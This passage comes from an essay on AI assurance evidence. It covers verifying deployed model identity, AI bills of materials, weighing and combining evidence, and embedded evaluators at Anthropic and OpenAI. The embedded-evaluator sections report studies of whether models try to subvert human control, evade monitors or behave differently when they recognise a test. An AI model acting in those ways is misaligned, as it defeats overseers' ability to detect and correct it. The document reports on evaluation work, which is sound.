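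3. The developer places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a time for releasing it, for example once public models exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and the test record.

A published hash proves little by itself, because a dishonest developer could attach the right hash to the wrong model. Releasing the escrowed copy would expose this, but perhaps years after the bank had made its lending decisions. For the time in between, Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing its weights.

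#### Proof from the provider

Engineers were already working on the problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, judges that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. It adds that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would tie outputs to specific weights. The report also describes what holds each method back:

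| Method | How it works | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The hardware certifies that it has loaded the expected model | Users must trust the chip maker, physical attacks may succeed, and the largest models don't fit in practice |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider produces a mathematical proof that a given model computed the output | Producing a proof has taken far longer than running the model |
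| Recomputation | Someone runs a logged input again and compares the outputs | The same model can give different outputs for the same input |

These obstacles are large. One proof system described in *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. On recomputation, Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to the same request in 1,000 runs, even with its temperature set to zero to suppress variation. Another system in the survey allows for such harmless differences by comparing a rough fingerprint of the model's internal calculations.

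*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype meant to let users verify that the model they are using is the one that passed an audit. The prototype runs benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, which costs 2.2 times as much as running them on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs large models. That might be acceptable for one audit but not for every answer the model gives.

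A larger trial became public the day before Tang's essay. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested a Google model inside a protected environment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their questions or the answers.

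The trial comes close to Tang's second step and makes it much harder for a developer to train on the test. But neither announcement describes a check that the tested weights are the ones Google serves to customers, so Tang's main objection still applies.

#### Tests that customers can run alone

Outsiders can gather some evidence of a model's identity without the provider's help by comparing its answers with those of a known model. Parikh's method asks for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound", because each model tends to repeat its own unusual answers. With 40 answers, it picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials, compared with about 1 per cent by chance.

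Parikh then tested 96 services that host open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. It called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. The audit cost $7.20. *KBF* (2026) used questions at the edge of a model's factual knowledge and found that 7 of 28 resellers' services were statistically inconsistent with the models they claimed to offer. Most of the 7 were sold as premium Claude models. The two studies cover different sellers, so neither gives a general rate of substitution.

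Finding the right model doesn't show that its settings are right. Of the 92 matching services, 18 still gave measurably different answers from other hosts of the same model. Hidden instructions are one possible reason. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 units of input text, against 12 for GPT-4o, which suggests that someone had added a long text to the question. Parikh couldn't see the text or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it. Added text can also cause false alarms. In one study that Parikh cites, two statistical tests wrongly rejected honest services that added instructions 67 and 53 per cent of the time.

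Tang's objection is therefore too strong for open models, whose published weights give outsiders something to compare with, but it holds for closed ones. As *From Models to Services* explains, a customer can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one, or compare the official service's answers with its past answers. Neither comparison shows whether the service runs the model described in the system card. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced developers to check from inside the company that the audited model is the deployed one.

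The bank could do something similar on a small scale by keeping 1,000 old applications and running them through the loan tool every week. If the scores change when the developer has announced no new version, the bank knows something has changed and can ask the developer what it was.

### Bills of materials

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what went into it. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their origins and licences. If someone finds a flaw in a component, everyone with such a list can check whether they use that component. An AI bill of materials adds datasets, models and the links between them. The bank could use one to discover that version 2.2 contains version 3.0 of the base model, and then look up the right card.

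The two dominant formats are SPDX, which organisations often choose for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX, which they often choose for managing security flaws. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors extended SPDX to AI. They considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, including fields for a model's training, its limitations and known biases in its data. Only 11 are compulsory, because the group preferred a short list that people would fill in over a complete one.

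The extension appeared in SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. ISO/IEC 5962:2021 is an earlier edition of SPDX without the AI fields, so a supplier that cites it has not committed to providing them.

US cybersecurity guidance refers to both formats for ordinary software, but their use for AI is limited. Rajbahadur and colleagues report industrial pilots, including one at a multinational company where the format could be used to generate parts of a model card. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a tool for producing these lists during training, attributes slow adoption to low awareness, immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping the lists up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half of respondents knew of software bills of materials.

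Automatic generation saves work but can't supply facts that nobody recorded. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a tool to create bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The compulsory fields were always complete, but they cover only the basic structure and identity of the model. Fields on limitations, responsible use and environmental effects were often weak or empty, as they were in the model cards the tool drew on. Since the researchers generated the bills themselves, the study doesn't show how many developers publish one.

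Even a complete bill of materials only lists a system's components. The bank could use it to see that the base model had changed from 3.0 to 3.1, but would need test results to know whether the change affected women's applications.

### Reopening a claim when its evidence expires

Someone has to act when a component changes. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each finding lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changes materially, the certificate loses its status or drops to a lower level until an auditor completes a review. They would check each area as often as its rate of change requires, with yearly or half-yearly checks for a company's governance, checks at each release or incident for technical decisions, and continuous checks for the behaviour of a hosted model.

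An assurance case suits this approach because it records which claims depend on which evidence. The bank could proceed as follows:

1. For each item of evidence, record the version, settings and population it covers, and a date after which it expires.
2. Connect those records to the tool's change log and to the weekly run of old applications.
3. When a condition fails, mark the evidence as expired and reopen every claim that depends on it.
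4. Repeat the test, or find another argument, before treating the goal as supported again.

If the bank raises its cut-off, it has to reassess the sub-claim about wrongful rejections but not the one about the predicted outcome, because the model still predicts the same thing. If the developer retrains the model to predict something else, the bank has to reassess both. This way, the bank doesn't repeat all its work after every small change, but it also can't keep citing July's report in November without checking that it still applies.

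The hard part is deciding which changes are material. If every change reopens a claim, staff will start to ignore the warnings. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting, and note that there is no agreed threshold for AI. A loose threshold can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose the bank retests only if the cut-off moves by more than 10 points, and then raises it by 5 points a month for six months. No single change triggers a test, but the cut-off is now 30 points from the one the laboratory examined. The bank should therefore measure change from the last tested configuration, not from last month's.

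Some established schemes already work this way. Companies with information security certificates must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change, and aviation organisations must seek an amended approval if changes mean they no longer meet the requirements. The practice is rare in AI. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessments as one-off snapshots, after which companies often update their systems without giving assessors new access. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026), which offers reusable templates, notes that earlier work treated updating as an isolated example rather than building it into a general structure. The Turing Institute's fairness software keeps collecting evidence as a system changes, so it could meet part of this need. Someone would still have to decide, before the bank began using its tool, which results would make the bank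 stop.

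## How evidence from different sources is weighed and combined

Even after discarding its expired reports and testing the tool again, the bank may hold several documents about one claim, such as the developer's test results, a consultant's review, the laboratory's new report and notes of conversations with staff. The people who wrote them had different interests and saw different things, and some may have copied from others. The bank has to decide how much weight to give each document and whether each adds anything to the others.

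### Who wrote it, what they saw and who could stop it

A reviewer can work for a separate organisation and still depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish. Permission matters even if the developer never edits a review, because the developer can withhold unfavourable ones. Suppose a review is favourable with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One favourable review then raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.80. If the developer instead commissions three separate reviews and releases one only if it is favourable, the chance of getting at least one favourable review is 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, so the published review raises the probability only to 0.67. A reader can't tell from the document which case applies, but developers could remove this doubt by announcing every review when it begins.

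METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under several sets of terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark wherever a conclusion drew on non-public evidence.

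These statements let a reader judge what kind of source each review is. They are unusual because developers mostly give outsiders access through individual contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose to grade audits of frontier developers by how much confidence they justify. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

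- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. It is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
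- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

They judge that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want the leading companies to pilot them. An assurance case that cites an audit at one of the lower levels should therefore list among its assumptions that the developer did not deceive the auditors.

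The levels grade the audit rather than the system. Auditors could have good reason to conclude from an AAL-2 audit that a model is dangerous, and an AAL-1 audit could turn up no problems because the auditors examined very little.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a frontier model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests miss harm during the company's own use of the model before release, weaknesses in the procedures around the model, and the effect of the model recognising that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with employee-level access.

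Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and report their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements.

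| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up the company's own research | Six staff in Anthropic's offices, with access to internal tools similar to that of its risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto, but it can redact set categories of information and decides what falls within them |
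| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

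EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) is one source for the terms at Anthropic. At OpenAI, METR also plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this work to a contractor's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

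OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

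A narrow scope does little harm if the claim is equally narrow. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception well in released models, that supports a claim about those models but not about internal ones. Limits on talking to staff seem more serious, because employees may know of a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is one of the rights that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Readers should treat such a refusal as a defeater for any conclusion that depends on the missing statement.

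Funding is another source of doubt. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has its own interest in their trusting the technology. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties and to wait for a period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

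#### A report without its best evidence

A company that has no veto over an outside assessment can still withhold much of the evidence behind it. METR could freely share the broadest conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

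A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a company can share such material in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

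In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra accepts that readers must trust an evaluator not to lie but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would also expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company.

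METR's report strengthens her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same evidence might well have reached a different conclusion. An outsider without that evidence can cite the report as METR's expert judgement but cannot check the reasoning, and should give the conclusion less weight than if the evidence were available. The report still deserves more weight than Anthropic's word alone, because METR was free to disagree.

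### Why counting documents misleads

White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement provides only limited confirmation, because METR worked from Anthropic's internal data and an error in those data could mislead both organizations.

The bank faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose two reports each state that the loan tool's gap in wrongful rejections is within two points. For each report, E is the favourable result and C is the bank's claim, with these illustrative values:

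P(E | C) = 0.8 and P(E | not C) = 0.2

The likelihood ratio, used earlier to measure the strength of single items of evidence, is 4 for each report. From a prior of 0.5, the first report alone gives a posterior of 0.80. How much the second report adds depends on where it came from.

| Origin of the second report | Both reports favourable, if C is true | Both reports favourable, if C is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
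|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate test | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 16 | 0.94 |
| A copy of the first report | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| A copy with probability one half | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 6 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the second report has a 0.5 chance of being a copy, in which case it is certain to agree with the first. Otherwise it has its usual chance of being favourable. The chance of agreement is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. This lowers the second report's own ratio from 4 to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

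Counting repeated reports of one test result as independent evidence is a mistake that gets worse with each copy. If a model card, a brochure, a consultant's summary, a news story and a slide presentation all repeat a result with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying the five ratios raises even prior odds to a posterior probability of 0.999, when the correct figure is 0.80.

Reports can also depend on each other without any copying. If two laboratories work separately but use the same old loan applications, a fault in the data affects both reports. The bank can multiply the ratios only if the reports are conditionally independent, which means that reading one report would not help someone who already knew whether the claim was true to predict the other. Even laboratories that only share a definition of "would have repaid" may fail this condition.

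A sensible precaution is to trace each document back to the observation it relies on and group the documents by origin. Documents that share only a method or a dataset can stay separate if the bank records what they share. After this grouping, a thick file often contains only two or three distinct pieces of evidence.

### Arguments with two legs

Engineers sometimes use a multi-legged argument, which supports the same claim in two or more ways, each meant to be sufficient or nearly so. They hope that if a hidden assumption undermines one leg, another will still hold. British nuclear regulators, for example, have long asked for two legs in the case for safety software: evidence that the developers worked well, and independent checks of the finished product.

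In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright of City University in London examined mathematically whether adding a second line of argument, or leg, increases confidence in a safety claim. They modelled an idealised safety system with one leg based on testing and another on verification, which checks the program against its specification. In one reasonably plausible example, the second leg cut the doubt remaining after the first by two thirds. But they also found that adding an entirely favourable second leg could leave less confidence than the first leg alone.

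The bank could run into something similar. Suppose two tests use the same file of past applications. There is a 10 per cent chance that a clerk's mistake gave the men and women in the file identical records, in which case any tool passes any comparison between them. The numbers are again illustrative:

- On a sound file, a fair tool passes the first test with probability 0.9 and an unfair one with probability 0.1.
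- The second test compares men and women in many narrow income bands. On a sound file, even a fair tool passes with probability only 0.3, because small groups differ by chance. An unfair tool passes with probability 0.1.
- Apart from the file, the tests are independent.

| Tests passed | Probability that the tool is fair | Probability that the file is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.10 |
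| First only | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Second only | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Either pass alone is evidence that the tool is fair. But together they make it much more likely that the file is faulty and both results are worthless, because even a fair tool would usually fail the second test on a sound file. If someone then checks the file and finds it sound, the probability that the tool is fair rises to 0.96. That check would help the bank more than a third test on the same data.

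Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether such reversals happen when real experts judge real systems. In practice, the assumptions shared by two legs of an argument should be tested separately.

According to the plan quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims in its work at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims are not independent, because both depend on the fourth. A monitor that cannot recognise subversion will miss it both in tests and in internal use, so if the fourth claim fails, the second and third lose much of their support together.

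### Adding up confidence

A Bayesian network does such calculations for a whole argument. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows a direct influence. Each node has a table of probabilities. The table for a report would give the probability that the report is favourable for each combination of a true or false claim and sound or faulty data. Software then calculates how each new piece of evidence changes the probabilities of the other statements. Both of the bank's examples above are small Bayesian networks.

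A Bayesian network can represent shared data and copying between sources, provided the author knows about them, but it needs many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32, and for a new AI system most of these would be guesses.

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. A consultant's report might justify a belief of 0.6 that the tool is fair and none that it is unfair, with 0.4 assigned to "don't know". If a second report supports the same claim, Dempster's rule combines the beliefs b₁ and b₂ as follows:

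combined belief = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

If two reports each support a claim to degree 0.6, combining them as independent evidence gives 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84. The formula gives the same result when one report is a copy of the other, even though the copy adds no evidence.

Conflict causes a different problem. Suppose one report justifies a belief of 0.9 that the tool is fair and another a belief of 0.9 that it is unfair, each leaving 0.1 uncommitted. The rule discards the combinations that contradict each other, which here have a weight of 0.81, and scales up what remains. The result is about 0.47 for fair, 0.47 for unfair and 0.05 uncommitted, so combining two contradictory reports leaves less belief uncommitted than either report did alone. Later versions of the theory handle conflict and dependence differently, but then the result depends on which version the assessor picks.

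*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examines twelve techniques, five based on Bayesian networks and five on Dempster-Shafer or similar methods. The inventors had mostly defended their techniques with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and found that every technique could give an implausible answer. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

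A formula could fail in this way by averaging confidence across hazards. Suppose an argument covers ten hazards. Nine score 0.99, and the tenth scores 0 because the engineers forgot it. The average is 0.89, although the system is safe only if all ten hazards are under control.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a more cautious rule for arguments whose conclusion follows if every premise is true. The doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises, whether or not the premises are independent. The bank's argument from a developer's certificate to the conclusion that the tool was fair needed seven premises, so 95 per cent confidence in each guarantees only 65 per cent confidence in the conclusion. The rule cannot account for a premise that the author left out.

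*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. This proved difficult, but it improved the safety case because the researchers had to state what each estimate depended on. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they replaced a panel of human experts with language models that revise their answers over several rounds. This makes the process more transparent, but models trained on much the same text may make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience.

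Numbers seem most useful here for finding which assumption matters most, as with the clerk's file. They are much less trustworthy as a pass mark. Cotra adds a reason specific to frontier AI, which is that companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Calculating a probability doesn't fix this, because a figure of 0.95 means little if nobody can say what would make the claim false.

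### Looking for defeaters instead

Another approach is to list the reasons the argument might be wrong, called defeaters, and deal with them one by one. In Assurance 2.0, a case is good enough when reviewers have looked hard for defeaters and can answer or knowingly accept every one they found. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had earlier proposed expressing confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, such as eight out of ten.

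It is better to read the list of doubts than to count how many have been answered. The count has the same weakness as counting documents. An author can raise the score by adding five trivial doubts and answering them all, and eight out of ten is a poor score if one of the two unanswered doubts is fatal to the argument.

Defeaters, which are reasons a claim may not hold, have to be documented in enough detail to be assessed. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers document them inconsistently and often leave out how they found a defeater or why they dismissed it. In June they proposed a standard card, inspired partly by model cards. They reviewed 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for good documentation, grouped under who, what, when, where, why and how. In one of their examples, a drone's operators claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater,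 which begins with "unless", is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

A card for the bank's shared data file might look like this:

| Heading | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| What | Both tests of the tool used the same file of past applications, so one fault could explain both results. A reviewer noticed this while tracing the reports to their sources. |
| When | December 2026, while reviewing the evidence for version 2.2 |
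| Who | A statistician from the bank's risk team, who had no part in choosing the tool |
| Where | The sub-claim about wrongful rejections; the sub-claim about the predicted outcome is unaffected |
| Why | If the men's and women's records are identical, any tool would pass. The bank could then go on rejecting good applicants. |
| How | Compare a sample of records with the original applications, and repeat the check if the laboratory receives a new file. A few wrong records may remain. |

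The card would also have room for the developer's reply and the bank's answer to it. Gohar and colleagues want teams to keep these exchanges, including the arguments they rejected, because an auditor cannot recover them from the finished case. A later reviewer with the same worry can see why the first reviewer dropped it and judge whether the reason still applies. Having to give a rationale and a severity for each defeater should also discourage trivial entries.

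Evidence for the cards themselves is still limited. Gohar and colleagues tried them on two safety-critical systems and say this shows initial feasibility, with user studies still to come. An obvious study would give two groups of reviewers the same assurance case with planted faults, one group with cards and one without, and count how many faults each group found.

A list of doubts can't include one that nobody has had. A calculated confidence level omits the same doubts, and the number makes the omission harder to see, whereas a list at least shows a newcomer what previous reviewers considered. These omissions are also a good reason to let outsiders talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", as Von Arx told NPR.

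The two approaches can be used together. A team with forty open defeaters cannot investigate them all before release, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a way to decide which to investigate first. With even rough probabilities, the bank would have known to check the file before paying for another test.

### Evidence that conflicts

When two sources disagree, a reviewer should first check that they assessed the same thing. They may have examined different versions, or one may have examined a component and the other the whole product, which can lead to an abstraction error. Agents are especially hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two testers using different software can therefore rank the same models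 in opposite orders and both be right. Different settings may also explain why organisations often publish different scores for the same test.

A reviewer can narrow some disagreements by separating the claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assurance case would treat these as two claims, the first supported by both organisations and the second in dispute, because a single verdict of agreement or disagreement would leave one of them out.

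If the conflict is real, averaging is a poor way to resolve it. Suppose the developer's card reports no gap between men and women, and the bank gives it the same likelihood ratio as before, 1.5. The laboratory then finds a six-point gap, which would occur with probability 0.1 if the tool were fair and 0.9 if it were not. From a prior of 0.5 that the tool is fair, the card alone gives 0.60 and the laboratory alone gives 0.10. Averaging the two gives 0.35. If the sources are independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives a posterior of only 0.14, because the card is weak evidence of fairness.

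When two equally strong sources disagree, they cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5, its value before any testing. But the bank now knows that at least one careful source is wrong or that the two measured different things, and finding out which is probably the most useful next step. The assurance case should therefore show the disagreement as an open defeater, as well as its effect on the total. Until the bank can explain the disagreement, it would be prudent to act on the worse result if wrongly doing so would harm applicants less than wrongly acting on the better one.

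The reviewer should also hold both reports to the same standard, because it is easy to look for faults only in the unwelcome one. If the bank checks the laboratory's data because the laboratory found a gap, it should check the developer's data just as closely.

### Evidence without a number

Much of what the embedded assessors see will be qualitative, such as conversations, decision records and the way staff respond to a warning. The bank has qualitative evidence too, including interviews that might suggest loan officers overrule the tool only for good reasons.

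Like a test result, the officers' answers support the claim to the extent that they would have been different if the claim were false. The reviewer should write down the expected difference before the interviews. A specific answer that someone can check is worth more than general reassurance. For example, if an officer says, "I overruled it on Tuesday because the applicant's income was out of date," the reviewer can look for the record of that decision.

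Inventing a precise likelihood ratio for an interview adds nothing, but a range can show whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.80 based on the other evidence, and the reviewer thinks the interviews have a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2. The posterior probability is then between 0.80 and 0.89. The bank can go ahead without narrowing that range if it requires only 0.75. If it requires 0.85, the decision depends on how much the reviewer trusts the interviews, and the bank should look for firmer evidence, such as the log of overruled decisions.

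Ratings such as "strong" and "weak" need reasons beside them, or two reviewers will use them differently. A useful entry in the bank's case might read: "Moderate. Six officers, interviewed separately, gave consistent accounts, but their manager chose them." A second reviewer who disagreed with the rating could then see which reasons to dispute.

A single remark can also outweigh a large table of results. If one engineer mentions that the team stopped running the fairness test in March, the bank can act on the remark without first estimating the probability that it is true. It should ask for the test records since March and treat every claim that depends on them as open until they arrive.

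## How shared practices for evidence develop

A second bank that bought the same loan tool would face the same questions about cut-off scores, versions and copied reports. It would save a lot of work if it could reuse the first bank's answers. One team's solution can become common practice in steps like these:

1. A team writes an assurance case for one system.
2. While writing, the team notices gaps, such as an error rate published without the cut-off score.
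3. It draws up a template with a field for each missing item.
4. Other teams reuse the template and adapt it.
5. A standards body or government institute turns the result into a standard or official guidance.

Goal Structuring Notation roughly followed this route, from one university in the early 1990s to a published community standard. For AI, there is more evidence about the early steps than the late ones. The Turing Institute's fairness team, for example, found that existing cards did not let it record its tests in enough detail, so it wrote a template that did. *TechOps* (2025) revised its documentation templates for the EU's AI Act after feedback from users, then tried them on real material, including a dataset of skin tones and a neural network that picks out human silhouettes in photographs. These trials show that people can fill in the templates, but not that readers make better decisions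 with them.

The UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) planned from the start for its assurance materials to be reused. Under *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), its policy on dependable AI, staff would test a template model card and sets of assurance questions on live projects before adding them to formal guidance. A year later, the MOD reported in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) that some of its organisations were tailoring a central assurance framework to their own work. This counts as reuse, though the MOD described its progress as "at a formative stage".

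### A system card for national security

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, tried to design a shared way for British security agencies to judge AI that outside suppliers had built, wholly or in part. Between June and September 2023, they interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

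One of the main complaints about model cards was that they usually have no separate spaces for claims and evidence. A government interviewee said that people can "just write down an opinion on the model card". Powell and Oswald also found that suppliers tend to promote their product instead of describing its limits. They saw the same mixing of claims and evidence in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long document without a fixed structure. An industry interviewee thought readers of such cards could easily be convinced by the evidence present and would struggle to see what was missing.

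The bank's case shows why separate columns for claims and evidence would help. A developer can fill a box headed "Fairness" with the sentence "the tool treats men and women fairly". On a form with separate columns, the same sentence leaves the evidence column empty, and even a reader who knows no statistics can see that evidence is missing.

Writers of assurance cases already have to support each claim. But Powell and Oswald heard that the cases can be hard to write and read, and that each has its own structure, so buyers struggle to compare products. They proposed a system card with fixed headings that would serve as the assurance case once filled in. They borrowed from Hugging Face's model card template and from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which British public bodies describe their algorithms. Officials had piloted that form in areas such as healthcare and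 policing and changed it after feedback, so some parts of the new template had already been tested and revised.

| Part of the card | What it records |
|---|---|
| Summary | The system and its version, and who fills in the card and who assesses it, as separate roles |
| Mission and legal compliance | Permitted and prohibited uses, the legal basis, and why the agency prefers AI to other options |
| Supply chain | Who carried out each stage of the work, and where the data, models, hardware and computing power came from |
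| Performance and security | Test results, reasons for the chosen measures and groups, and reports of simulated attacks |
| Ethics | How the team dealt with fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Future review | Staff training, monitoring, ways to report errors, and dates for updates |

The agency would complete the part on mission and law by itself, and suppliers would ideally help with three of the other parts. If a supplier refused to share something, the agency could try to require it by contract. "Contract is king," one police lawyer said. Suggested clauses include a right to audit the supplier and a duty to keep a copy of the system as it was when harm occurred. The City of Amsterdam and the EU had already published model clauses for buying AI. A buyer with enough bargaining power can therefore spread a practice through its contracts without waiting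 for a standard.

A completed card would probably not be a full assurance case, because its parts are topics and an assurance case also needs an argument from the evidence to a claim. The instructions call for reasons behind the choice of performance measures and, in the ethics part, an explanation of how the evidence supports the goal. Most of the other instructions call only for details. An agency could therefore end up with organized evidence but no stated conclusion. It could easily fix this by starting each part with the claim at issue and adding a sentence on why the evidence is enough.

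### Fixed tests or a portfolio

A template lists the subjects to cover, but people still have to choose the tests. Powell and Oswald compared two ways of choosing. In the first, every system goes through the same series of standard tests. In the second, an agency keeps a portfolio of techniques and picks the ones that suit each use.

Fixed tests make products easy to compare, and experts can concentrate on checking that a small number of tests work. However, tests for qualities such as fairness are harder to standardise than tests for technical performance. Several interviewees worried that people would come to rely too much on whatever produces a score. People can also run a fixed series of tests without asking whether the tests suit the product.

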